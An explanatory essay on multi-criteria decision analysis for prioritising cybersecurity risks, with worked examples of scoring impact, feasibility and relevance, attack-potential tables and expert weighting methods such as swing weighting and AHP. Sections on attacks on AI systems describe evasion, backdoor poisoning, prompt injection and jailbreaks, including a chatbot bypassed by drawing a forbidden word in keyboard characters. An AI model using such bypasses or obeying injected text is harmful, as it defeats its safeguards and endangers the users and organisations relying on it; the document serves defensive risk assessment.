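# Multi-criteria decision analysis in cybersecurity risk, and its use in scoring attacks on AI systems

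## Cyber risk, attacks on AI systems and multi-criteria scores

Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a family of methods for ranking or choosing among options using several criteria. It developed in operations research from the early 1960s, and a typical use is deciding where to put a power station when the cheapest site is not the safest. In cybersecurity, the options are usually attacks, software flaws or defences. Security teams often use MCDA without calling it that, as when they rate each threat by how much damage it could do and how easily an attacker could carry it out, then combine the two ratings into one score and rank the threats by it. Researchers now develop such scores for attacks on AI systems too, including image classifiers, chatbots and agents (programs in which a language model uses tools and acts on a user's behalf).

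Teams want a ranked list because they have more flaws than they can fix. The public catalogue of software flaws gives each one a CVE number. By 13 November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs for the year (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, counted slightly fewer for 2026 and 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching code with AI tools.

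Attackers use very few of these flaws. VulnCheck counts 1,363 exploited so far in 2026, or about 1.4%. Google's threat researchers counted only 141 between January and August (Greig, 2026, *Google*). The totals differ by a factor of nearly ten, so the two groups must be counting differently, but on either count a team that fixed flaws in order of arrival would spend nearly all its time on ones that attackers haven't used.

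Knowing which flaws attackers use shortens the list of flaws to patch but doesn't determine the order in which to patch them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers use, and the telecoms company Verizon examined how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with them in 2025. The median organisation had only 16 of the catalogue's flaws to patch. But organisations fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix was 43 days, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*.

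### Threat, vulnerability, consequence and risk

A vulnerability is a weakness in the design, construction or running of a system that someone could exploit or trigger by accident. A threat is a harmful event that a vulnerability makes possible, such as the theft of a customer database. An attack is a deliberate attempt to cause such an event. These definitions follow *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026). The consequence, which most scoring systems call impact, is the harm that follows if the event happens.

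The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines risk as a measure of how much a possible event threatens someone or something, typically a function of the harm the event would do and the chance that it occurs. The simplest such function multiplies the chance by the loss.

Severity is narrower than risk because it describes only how bad a flaw is in itself, not how likely anyone is to use it against a given system. The best-known severity score, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), runs from 0 to 10 and "is not a measure of risk", according to NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* page.

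Suppose two servers have the same flaw, with a severity score of 9.8. One is exposed to the internet and holds customer records. The team estimates a 30% chance of a successful attack on it this year, with a loss of $1 million if that happens. The other is a test machine on an isolated network, with an estimated chance of 0.1% and a loss of $10,000. The expected losses are $300,000 and $10, even though the severity score is the same.

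Severity is still useful, mainly to people who cannot see where the software runs. In October 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, decided to accept private reports only for flaws they would rate high or critical, and to have people report the rest publicly. Cornelißen reports that over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below that threshold. The maintainers cannot know which copies of curl are on exposed machines, so they sort by severity. A company that runs curl knows this about its own copies, or could find out, and can treat severity as only one factor in the risk.

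### The parts of a multi-criteria analysis

Any multi-criteria analysis has the same few parts. The alternatives are the things to rank, and the criteria are the respects in which someone judges them. A rating records how one alternative does on one criterion. Here are two attacks on an ordinary company, with ratings out of 10, where a higher feasibility means an easier job for the attacker:

| Attack | Impact | Feasibility |
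|---|---|---|
| Steal the customer database through a flaw in the web server | 8 | 3 |
| Trick an employee into giving up a password | 5 | 9 |

To rank the attacks in the table, the team also needs weights, which set how much a change on one criterion counts against a change on another, and a combination rule, which turns each row into a score or a place in the ranking. A common rule multiplies each rating by its weight and adds up the results. With a weight of 0.6 on impact and 0.4 on feasibility, the database theft scores 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.0 and the password trick scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.6, so the password trick ranks first. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the scores are 7.0 and 5.8, and the database theft ranks first. With the same ratings, the order changes when the weight on impact passes two-thirds.

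Some rankings do not depend on the choice of weights. A third attack with an impact of 4 and a feasibility of 2 would come last under any positive weights, because both of the others score higher on both criteria. The choice matters for pairs like the one in the table, where each attack scores higher on one criterion. Someone has to judge how to trade one criterion against the other to rank such a pair, and the final score does not show that the order depends on that judgement.

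A multi-criteria rule can set a deadline instead of producing a score. In June 2026 CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and let lower-risk ones wait. Four criteria determine the deadline: whether the affected machine is open to the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue of exploited flaws, whether an attacker can automate the attack, and how much control a successful attack gives. The shortest deadline, according to Cornelißen, is three days, and it comes with a forensic check for an intruder who may already be inside.

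If each of those questions has two possible answers, there are sixteen combinations, and someone had to decide which of them share a deadline. Judging whether an exposed machine with an unexploited flaw is more urgent than a hidden machine with an exploited one means weighting exposure against exploitation, even though the rule contains no weights.

The choice of criteria matters as much. CISA's fourth question is about technical impact, whereas *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) puts business impact alongside exploitation data and exposure. A flaw that gives an attacker full control of a spare test machine has a large technical impact but a small business impact, so it can rank near the top of the list under the first criterion and near the bottom under the second.

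### Attacks on AI systems

Adversarial machine learning studies attacks that exploit how a model learns or decides, and defences against them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's current taxonomy of these attacks, which groups them by the type of AI system, the stage of the model's life at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge.

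In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input so that a trained model misreads it, often in a way that a person would not notice or would think nothing of. Researchers have fooled a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs. Real attackers can use much simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 evasion attempts among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using the optimisation methods common in the research literature. Rating evasion as infeasible because the mathematics is hard would therefore overlook these attacks.

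Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker inserts or alters training examples so that the model learns behaviour the attacker wants. One version plants a backdoor, so the model works normally unless an input contains a pattern the attacker chose.

Other attacks steal information. In model extraction, the attacker tries to learn a model's architecture or parameters (the numbers set during training), for example by sending it queries and studying the answers. Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training data, which is a serious leak if, say, the data came from patients of an HIV clinic.

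Language models brought two more kinds of attack, prompt injection and jailbreaks. Prompt injection gets a model, or the application around it, to treat the attacker's text as instructions. The injection is direct if the attacker types the text in, and indirect if the application reads it from a web page, email or document. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent.

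The categories overlap. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that a jailbreak can be a kind of prompt injection or the goal of one, and that many real attacks combine several techniques. An indirect injection might arrive in a poisoned document, be disguised with unusual Unicode characters, leak the application's hidden instructions and then trigger a tool with too many permissions. This complicates ranking, because a team that lists "prompt injection" and "document poisoning" in separate rows may be rating one attack twice.

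The feasibility of an attack depends partly on how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture, parameters and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works inside but may be able to send queries and see the answers. Gray-box attacks fall in between, as when the attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters.

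Keeping a model closed gives it only limited protection. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods can evade a classifier with few queries, typically under 1,000. An attacker can also train a substitute model, develop a white-box attack on it, and then use that attack on the real target, where it often still works. An attack should therefore not get a low feasibility rating just because its inventors had white-box access.

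Knowledge of the model may hardly matter in indirect prompt injection. The attacker might never query the model, and only needs to leave text where the application will read it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang put this attacker in a separate category, defined by control over outside content such as web pages, PDFs, support tickets or code repositories.

### Why older scores fit these attacks badly

Scores for software flaws were developed for mistakes in code. An engineer can usually find the faulty lines, fix them and release a new version, after which the flaw affects only people who have not updated. A model's vulnerability to evasion or jailbreaks lies in what the model learned, so there is no faulty line to fix. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that refuses a request containing a forbidden word, but answers it when the user draws the word as a picture made of keyboard characters.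 The developer can train the model to catch that trick, but this gives little assurance that it will catch other tricks.

Cryptographers can often prove that an algorithm is secure under stated conditions. No comparable proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use, so developers mostly adopt defences because they seem to work in tests. Many of these defences have later failed. One group of researchers got around 13 published defences against evasion, and two researchers had earlier bypassed 10 methods for detecting it. A score that counts a defence as a fix can therefore go out of date as soon as someone publishes a better attack.

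Chance also enters in a way that a rating such as "low" or "high" difficulty handles poorly. The same jailbreak may work on one attempt and fail on the next, since language models usually choose their words partly at random. Testers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its aim. (Software exploits sometimes fail too, so this is a difference of degree.)

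An attack's success rate means little without the number of attempts the attacker can make. If a jailbreak works 2% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who can make 100 attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the service locks the account after three attempts, the probability is about 6%. Real attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, because a model that resists a prompt once may resist it every time, but the gap is wide enough that the two services need different feasibility ratings.

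The harm from an attack depends on what the model is connected to. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that the same text can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous in an agent with permission to write to a database. Similarly, they note that exposing an application's hidden instructions may matter little if the instructions only give general guidance on behaviour, but a great deal if they contain passwords.

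This makes severity hard to define. An analyst can describe what control an attacker would gain from a flaw in a web server, but can say little about how bad a prompt injection is without knowing what the model can read, send, change or buy. Older scores make some allowance for local conditions (CVSS has Environmental metrics for them), but with an agent those conditions account for most of the harm.

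They also change quickly. NIST cautions that any risk assessment is valid only for a limited time, because systems, threats and the organisation's work all change. For an agent, the change can be as small as one new connection. A team might rate prompt injection as minor when its assistant can only read calendars. If a colleague connects the assistant to the payment system the next day, that rating becomes wrong, even though the model and the attack are the same.

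## Impact, feasibility and relevance as criteria

Teams that score attacks on AI systems mostly rate an attack's impact, its feasibility, and its relevance to the system at hand. FRAME, which has its own section below, uses all three. People often confuse each criterion with a similar one, which can change a ranking.

### Impact and severity

Impact is the harm done if an attack succeeds. The car industry's security standard, ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), gives one of the more exact definitions, an estimate of the damage or physical harm from a "damage scenario", or bad outcome for someone on the road. Analysts rate the outcome's effect on safety, money, operation and privacy on four levels, from negligible to severe.

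The impact of an attack is its outcome, which is separate from the severity of the flaw it exploits. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, tell analysts to rate impact by the consequence and never by how serious the technique looks. Stealing a cryptographic key from a car affects safety only if the key gives access to a function such as the brakes. An attack on the interior light has the same limited impact whether it requires a screwdriver or a laboratory.

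A team that uses a CVSS severity score as its impact rating and then rates feasibility separately counts ease of attack twice, because CVSS already includes metrics for how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw.

### Feasibility and likelihood

Feasibility is how far an attacker can meet the attack's requirements for access, knowledge, skill and resources. Likelihood is the chance that the attack does harm in a given period, which also depends on whether anybody tries:

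chance of harm = chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds

Feasibility mainly affects how likely an attack is to succeed if someone attempts it. With a published design to copy, almost anyone could put stickers on a stop sign to confuse a car's camera, but few people have a reason to. If an attempt would work 90% of the time, and the chance that anyone in a given town makes one this year is 1 in 1,000, the chance of harm is 0.09%. A fraud against a bank's chatbot that works only 10% of the time, but that someone is certain to try this year, has a 10% chance of doing harm, which is more than 100 times as high even though the attack is harder.

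Analysts can seldom put a number on the first term. *CEM:2022* (2022), the evaluation manual for Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, treats an attacker's motivation separately from the effort an attack needs. A very motivated attacker will probably attack and an unmotivated one will not, but according to the manual, it is difficult to derive a probability from levels of motivation in between.

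The car standard expresses risk as feasibility and impact, and leaves out likelihood. itemis' *Attack Feasibility*, a software vendor's glossary entry, justifies this by arguing that random failures have probabilities, whereas deliberate attackers choose the path that requires the least effort. This overstates the difference, because attackers as a group have habits that can be counted. For example, they exploit only a small share of software flaws. But a designer has no such counts for a car that is not yet on the road, or for an attack that exists only in research papers, and can still judge how much effort an attack would take.

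Feasibility ratings tend to get treated as likelihoods. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) rates the feasibility of an attack path as high, then calls the same rating a "likelihood" when it looks up the risk. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) equates low effort with a higher likelihood of a successful attack. The term is reasonable if it means the chance that an attempt succeeds, but a manager could easily read it as a forecast of whether an attack will happen.

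### Attack potential

The most fully worked-out way to rate feasibility is a method called attack potential. The analyst judges how much effort an attack needs on five factors, gives points for each and adds them up. The method comes from the Common Criteria, and the car standard offers a version of it as one of three example approaches. Breier and Hou list the points in the car version:

| Factor | What it covers | Points |
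|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Finding the weakness, then developing and carrying out the attack | Up to 1 day 0; 1 week 1; 1 month 4; 6 months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | General skill in the technology and in attacking it | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Information about this particular product | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
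| Window of opportunity | The access that the attack needs | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Hardware and software tools | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke kinds 9 |

The points measure difficulty, so a high total means low feasibility. A total of 0–13 is high feasibility, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, and 25 or more very low.

The Common Criteria manual gives the example of an attack in which someone guesses another user's PIN. In the worst case the PIN has four digits. The digits cannot repeat or run in sequence, which leaves 5,026 possibilities. A lockout rule limits the attacker to about one guess a minute, so finding the PIN takes 2,513 minutes on average, or about 42 hours. That adds 1 point for elapsed time. The attacker needs no skill, inside knowledge or special equipment, and easy access adds 1 more point, for a total of 2. The manual's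 own total is 1, apparently because it counts easy access as zero, but the attack is very easy under either total.

In the sticker attack, suppose the attacker buys the same camera unit second-hand, trains a substitute model and tests designs on it. This takes an expert (6), public information (0), easy access to a road sign (1), and a desktop computer and colour printer (0). If the work takes a month, elapsed time adds 4, the total is 11 and feasibility is high. If it takes six weeks, elapsed time adds 17, the total is 24 and feasibility drops two bands to low.

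Other versions of the table give different totals. The Common Criteria table has finer time steps and gives six weeks only 7 points, so the total would be 14. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* gives 10 points for anything up to six months, so the total would be 17. Both totals fall in the 14–19 band. Smartcard evaluators use other tables. According to GlobalPlatform (2026), they score the discovery of an attack separately from its later use, and a card with a total below 16 gets no resistance rating. A total is therefore meaningless without its table, and the Common Criteria manual states that its own values are "not mathematically proven".

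The rating also depends on who the attacker is and what others have already published. Once a working sticker design is online, a layman can print it and put it up in an afternoon, for a total of 1. Breier and Hou found the same effect in attacks on car hardware. One of their examples uses an electromagnetic pulse to make a car's computer skip a check on its software:

| Attacker | Total | Feasibility |
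|---|---|---|
| First to develop the attack, with own unit | 27 | Very low |
| Follower with own unit | 11 | High |
| Follower in a repair workshop | 15 | Medium |
| Follower who must reach someone else's car unnoticed | 21 | Low |

For an attack with major impact, the risk value ranges from 1 to 4 on the standard's five-point scale. Because cars stay in service for well over a decade, Breier and Hou recommend rating for a follower, who can reuse earlier groundwork, unless evidence shows that every attacker must repeat it. The same rule makes sense for jailbreaks, which people can copy and paste, although a developer who blocks a published prompt may raise the effort again.

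The standard's two simpler approaches give steadier ratings but miss large differences between physical attacks. One uses only the attack vector and rates every attack that needs physical access as very low feasibility. The other uses the exploitability part of CVSS, which cannot exceed 0.91 for a physical attack, and any score up to 1.05 counts as very low. Under both, a key that unlocks a whole fleet and sits behind an open debug port gets the same rating as a key inside a tested secure chip. The attack potential approach can at least distinguish these two cases.

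It is less clear whether effort should be a single number. According to the Common Criteria manual, an attacker can often substitute one factor for another, such as expertise for time. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, measured the effort of attacking machine-learning models in autonomous vehicles and concluded that no single value could represent it, so analysts must interpret four separate ones. Four values describe an attack better but do not rank it against another. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) keeps the sum, using attack potential to rate attacks on the cameras of self-driving cars.

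### Relevance

Relevance is whether an attack matters for a given system and attacker. ISO/SAE make this a separate step, called triage, in which analysts decide whether a piece of security information is relevant to a particular component.

An attack can be easy and damaging in general but irrelevant to the system being assessed. For example, planting hidden instructions in a web page takes little effort and can be very damaging, but it can't harm an assistant that reads no outside content.

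An attack may also be irrelevant because the attacker has an easier route to the same harm. Breier and Hou define this precisely. Let C(P) be the set of harms that attack path P can cause, and v(P) its levels on the five factors of attack potential. Path P′ dominates P if

C(P′) ⊇ C(P), and v(P′) ≤ v(P) on every factor.

An attacker who wants cars to run a stop sign can put a bag over it, which takes a minute and no expertise. The bag dominates adversarial stickers, unless the attacker needs the sign to look normal to people. Dominance can also be temporary. Reading a key through an open debug port dominates an elaborate attack on the same key, but once an engineer closes the port, the elaborate attack may be the easiest one left.

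Relevance overlaps with impact and feasibility. If an attack has no way into the system, its feasibility is zero, and if the system holds nothing of value, the attack's impact is zero. A separate relevance rating adds information only if it covers something else, such as whether an organisation's attackers want what the attack would give them.

### Tests for a set of criteria

A good set of criteria is complete, contains no redundancy and, if the team plans to add up the ratings, has preferentially independent members.

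A set of criteria is complete if two attacks with the same rating on every criterion always deserve the same place in the ranking. Impact and feasibility alone are not a complete set. If two attacks tie on both, but criminals can make money from only one, most teams would want to deal with that one first.

In *Multicriteria Decision Framework for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment and Management*, Ganin, Quach and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier methods for assessing cyber risk and found that the main fault was incompleteness. The methods typically left out at least one of threat, vulnerability and consequence, and they failed to combine the physical, informational and human sides of a system into advice on what to do. Consequence here corresponds to impact, and vulnerability is close to feasibility. Threat brings in the attacker, including motives, which attack potential leaves out.

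Ganin and colleagues' framework represents threat, vulnerability and consequence through a set of criteria and uses these to assess the overall utility of possible defences. Because it compares defences instead of attacks, an analyst can assess a risk and choose a response with one method. They illustrate this by ranking five strategies for improving security in a hypothetical case, which demonstrates the procedure but cannot show that the top strategy would prevent more harm than the others. They accept that the method does not necessarily remove bias and subjectivity, but claim that it produces a transparent ranking that people can justify from their values and the technical data.

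Redundant criteria count the same factor twice. In the earlier example, the database theft rated 8 for impact and 3 for feasibility, and the password trick rated 5 and 9. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the theft comes first, by 6.5 to 6.2. Suppose someone adds "low skill needed" as a third criterion, although feasibility already includes skill, and rates the theft 3 and the password trick 9. If the new criterion has a weight of 0.3 and the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the password trick comes first, by 6.8 to 5.7, even though the team has learned nothing new about either attack.

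Breier and Hou require each consideration to be counted only once, a rule that can be hard to follow. Under the Common Criteria table, an attack that needs five weeks of access to the product gets 7 points for elapsed time and another 10 for its window of opportunity. The manual scores both because long access raises the risk of detection as well as the work involved. Even so, the same five weeks add 17 points to the score, before any points for skill or equipment.

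Preferential independence concerns how criteria interact. A criterion is preferentially independent of the others if the order of two alternatives that differ only on that criterion stays the same whatever ratings they share on the rest. In symbols, write an alternative as (x, z), where x is its rating on one criterion and z stands for its ratings on the others, and let ≽ mean "ranks at least as high as". The condition is that, for all x, x′, z and z′,

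(x, z) ≽ (x′, z) implies (x, z′) ≽ (x′, z′).

A weighted sum always satisfies this condition, because the shared ratings add the same amount to both scores and cancel out.

Impact is not preferentially independent of feasibility. Two impossible attacks with impacts of 2 and 9, written as (impact, feasibility) pairs, are (2, 0) and (9, 0). Neither deserves any effort, so they tie, and (2, 0) ≽ (9, 0). Preferential independence would then require (2, 5) ≽ (9, 5), which wrongly ranks a minor attack at least as high as an equally feasible and far more harmful one. A weighted sum avoids this error only by scoring impossible attacks wrongly. With weights of 0.6 on impact and 0.4 on feasibility, an impossible attack with an impact of 10 scores 6.0, while a possible attack rated 5 on both criteria scores 5.0.

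Arguably, few attacks are impossible, and the lowest feasibility rating in the car standard is "very low" rather than zero. Without zeros, the condition can hold, meaning that the more harmful of two equally feasible attacks always ranks higher. But a weighted sum still gives each step in feasibility a fixed value, whereas the effect of that step on expected loss depends on how harmful the attack is. Raising the chance of a successful attack from 1% to 2% adds $10,000 to the expected loss if the attack would cost $1 million, but only $100 if it would cost $10,000. Multiplying the ratings, or using a gate, avoids the problem with impossible attacks.

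*Multiple Criteria Decision Making Under XORness* (2026) still makes this mistake. It assesses cyberthreats to a power grid on execution likelihood, severity of disruption, detection time, response time and difficulty of attribution. Because its method is built on a weighted sum, a scenario that nobody could execute would still score points for the disruption it would cause. The criteria may also count some harm twice, if a slow response contributes to the severity of a disruption.

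Adding up criteria that depend on each other is the problem, and not every MCDA method has to do this. *Assessing the quality of different MCDA methods* (2008) compares methods partly on whether they allow for such dependence.

### Relevance as a weight or a filter

A team can give relevance a weight like any other criterion, or use it first to remove attacks from the list. One reason to filter first is that, in a weighted sum, high impact and feasibility can make up for a lack of relevance. Suppose impact and feasibility each have a weight of 0.4 and relevance has 0.2. An irrelevant attack rated 9, 9 and 0 scores 7.2 and ranks above a relevant one rated 6, 6 and 10, which scores 6.8.

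*Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) scores an organisation's controls, such as data protection and robust training, using a variation of the weighted sum. In the second of its ten steps, the assessor removes controls that do not apply, such as checks on label quality when the model learns from unlabelled data. The framework predates concerns about prompt injection and jailbreaks and is now mainly of historical interest.

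The arithmetic shows why that step matters. Each control has a base weight b from 0 to 5 for how much it contributes to, say, confidentiality, and a rating m from 0 to 5 for how much it protects a given asset. Its share of the asset's protection score is

bᵢmᵢ / Σ bₖmₖ.

In one example from Breier and colleagues, three controls have base weights of 0, 2 and 4 and ratings of 1, 2 and 5. Multiplying each weight by its rating gives 0, 4 and 20, so the controls' shares of the total are 0, 0.17 and 0.83. Suppose the organisation has half implemented the second control, and the third does not apply to the asset. If the assessor keeps the third control with a score of zero, the asset's protection is 0.17 × 0.5, or about 0.08 out of 1. If the assessor removes it, the second control's share becomes 1 and protection is 0.5. An assessor could also inflate the score by removing a control that the organisation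 had neglected, so Breier and colleagues require valid, documented reasons for each removal.

Relevance often comes in degrees, which favours treating it as a weight rather than a filter. A filter makes a doubtful judgement final, because once a team has removed an attack, nobody rates it or sees how bad the mistake would be. Car makers who dismissed every attack that needs physical access would have missed all ten of the published attacks that Breier and Hou examined. A low weighted rating would at least have kept them on the list.

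"Relevance" can mean whether an attack has any path into the system or how much attackers want to use that path. The first is nearly a yes-or-no question and suits a filter, while the second is a matter of degree and belongs in an estimate of likelihood. Breier and Hou use a filter of the first kind, which excludes a path only if no attacker in scope can use it or an easier path permanently dominates it. In their worked example of a car's gateway computer, the filter excludes two of eight paths.

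They also record the assumption behind each exclusion, so that it can be reviewed if the system changes. One of the two paths is excluded only because software on the gateway chip cannot control the chip's voltage or clock, and it would need to be reconsidered if a different chip allowed this. A team that rules out indirect prompt injection because its assistant reads no outside content could likewise record that reason, and reassess the risk when someone connects the assistant to email.

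## What a weight means and how experts are asked for it

A team that keeps relevance as a weighted criterion must set weights for relevance, impact and feasibility. In a weighted sum, a weight is an exchange rate between criteria, and it depends on the ranges that the ratings cover. The natural question to ask experts, which criterion is more important and by how much, is therefore incomplete because it does not mention those ranges.

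### Weights as exchange rates

In a weighted sum, if two criteria have weights w₁ and w₂, an attack that gains one point on the first must lose w₁/w₂ points on the second to keep the same score. *A Comparison of Weighting Methods in Power Plant Siting* (Hobbs, 1980) therefore requires the weights to be proportional to the value of a unit change on each criterion. Otherwise they do not match the trade-offs decision makers would accept.

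Suppose a company says that impact matters twice as much as feasibility, and sets the weights at 2/3 and 1/3. It has two attacks to rank. A leak of customer records would cost $600,000, and 20% of attempts would succeed. A refund fraud through the company's chatbot would cost $500,000, and 60% of attempts would succeed. Feasibility runs from 0 (no attempt succeeds) to 10 (every attempt does), so the attacks rate 2 and 6. Impact also runs from 0 to 10, but the company has not said what losses those numbers stand for. Here are two possibilities:

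| Losses that rate 0 and 10 on impact | Impact of leak | Impact of fraud | Score of leak | Score of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 and $1 million | 6 | 5 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| $400,000 and $600,000 | 10 | 5 | 7.3 | 5.3 |

The attacks and weights are the same, but the fraud ranks first on the wide scale and the leak ranks first on the narrow one. On both scales, one point of impact counts as much as two points of feasibility, or 20 percentage points in the probability of success. A point of impact is $100,000 on the wide scale but only $20,000 on the narrow one, so each dollar of harm counts five times as much on the narrow scale. To keep the original trade-off, the company would have to cut the ratio of the impact weight to the feasibility weight from 2 to 0.4. The fraud would then lead again, by 5.7 to 4.3.

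*Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis* also points out that, for weighted averages in general, the ranking depends on the scoring scales even when the weights stay the same. So "impact matters twice as much as feasibility" has no definite meaning until someone states the range of each scale.

There are two common ways to set a range. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British civil servants, calls them local and global scales. A local scale runs from the worst to the best of the options being compared, while a global scale has ends that do not depend on those options. A global scale suits a list of attacks better because the list keeps growing. On a local scale, one unusually damaging new attack raises the top of the impact range, which changes every other attack's rating and should change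 the weights too.

Many scoring forms have neither kind of scale and only list the numbers 1 to 5 under "impact". The guide accepts undefined levels for light-touch work but warns that people may then interpret the range differently. If one expert takes 5 to mean a bad week and another takes it to mean bankruptcy, averaging their weights combines trade-offs made over different ranges.

### Swing weighting

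Swing weighting builds the ranges into the question. Here is how an analyst might use it with one expert and three criteria:

1. The analyst describes both ends of each range. Say impact runs from a loss of $50,000 to a loss of $1 million, feasibility from "specialists need six months" to "a layman needs a day", and relevance from "no known attacker wants this" to "a known group is pursuing it".
2. The expert imagines an attack at the bottom of all three ranges and picks the one criterion whose swing from bottom to top would make the attack most urgent. That swing gets 100 points. Say it is impact.
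3. The expert gives the other swings points relative to that 100, say 60 for feasibility and 40 for relevance.
4. The analyst divides each number by the total of 200, which gives weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20.
5. The analyst works out a trade-off that these weights imply and asks whether the expert accepts it.

If urgency rises evenly with the size of the loss, the relevance swing is worth 40% of the $950,000 impact range, or $380,000. So the expert should find a $430,000 attack that nobody is pursuing exactly as urgent as an equally feasible $50,000 attack that a known group is pursuing. An expert who finds this absurd should change the points.

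Now suppose the team discovers an attack that would cost $5 million and extends the impact scale to include it. The range becomes about 5.2 times as wide, so the impact swing should get 521 points against the same 60 and 40, and the weights become 0.84, 0.10 and 0.06. If the expert keeps the old weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, a full swing in relevance unintentionally becomes worth almost $2 million of harm instead of $380,000.

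The starting number also affects the answers. *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) compared swing weighting with SMART, in which the expert starts by giving 10 points to the least important criterion. People tended to move away from the starting number in roughly even steps. In one illustration, the same person might give four criteria 10, 20, 40 and 70 points under SMART, but 70, 80, 90 and 100 under swing weighting. The top criterion then gets a weight of 0.50 under SMART and 0.29 under swing weighting. Pöyhönen concludes that people's numbers mostly reflect only the order of the criteria, whereas a weighted sum treats them as exact ratios.

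Trade-off questions, in which the expert adjusts one option until it is exactly as good as another, have a similar problem. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, had 336 people weigh three features of an apartment. Each person answered several versions, and the weights shifted depending on whether the questions compared everything with the most important feature or the least important one. Using both as reference points reduced the bias. A team with time for only one check could similarly ask for weights twice, once from the most important criterion down and once from the least important up.

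### The analytic hierarchy process

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) is based on an expert's comparisons of criteria, two at a time (Saaty, 1999, *The Seven Pillars of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*). It is popular partly because each question is short. Researchers have used it to rank attacks on machine-learning models.

The expert answers on a scale from 1 to 9. A 1 means that two criteria are equally important, 3 that one is moderately more important, 5 strongly, 7 very strongly and 9 extremely, with even numbers for answers in between. The opposite comparison gets the reciprocal, so if impact scores 2 against feasibility, feasibility scores 1/2 against impact. The expert therefore compares each pair only once, which takes three questions for three criteria and 45 for ten.

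Suppose an expert rates impact 2 against feasibility, feasibility 3 against relevance, and impact 4 against relevance. The analyst writes the answers as a matrix:

| | Impact | Feasibility | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Feasibility | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| Relevance | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |

One way to get weights is to take the geometric mean of each row, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product. The means are ∛8 = 2.00, ∛1.5 = 1.14 and ∛(1/12) = 0.44. Dividing each by their sum, 3.58, gives weights of about 0.56 for impact, 0.32 for feasibility and 0.12 for relevance. Saaty's procedure uses the matrix's principal eigenvector, which gives the same weights when there are three criteria.

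The expert's answers are slightly inconsistent. If impact is twice as important as feasibility, and feasibility is three times as important as relevance, then impact should be six times as important as relevance, but the expert answered 4. An answer of 6 would have given weights of exactly 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

AHP has a measure of this mismatch, the consistency ratio. The analyst multiplies the matrix by the weights, which for the impact row gives 1 × 0.558 + 2 × 0.320 + 4 × 0.122 = 1.686, and divides the result by the weight of impact, 0.558. The answer is about 3.018, and the other two rows give the same number apart from rounding. This is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, λ. For n criteria and perfectly consistent answers it equals n, and otherwise it is larger. The consistency index is

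CI = (λ − n) / (n − 1) = (3.018 − 3) / 2 ≈ 0.009.

The consistency ratio is this index divided by the average index of matrices filled in at random, which is about 0.58 for three criteria. This expert's ratio is 0.016, well below the 0.10 that analysts usually treat as the upper limit.

That limit is loose. With the other two answers fixed, the expert could have given any whole number from 3 to 9 for impact against relevance and still passed. Across those answers, the weight on impact would have ranged from 0.53 to 0.64.

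The consistency ratio also measures only whether an expert's answers fit together, not whether they are right. Suppose a colleague holds the opposite view and gives the reciprocal of every answer, so that relevance is 4 against impact. Relevance now gets a weight of about 0.63 and impact 0.14, but the ratio is still 0.016. A third person who thinks all criteria are equally important, or who answers 1 every time to finish early, gets a perfect ratio of 0. A high ratio is a sign that something is wrong with the answers, but a low one doesn't show that the expert thought about them or that the resulting ranking would direct effort to the attacks that do the most harm.

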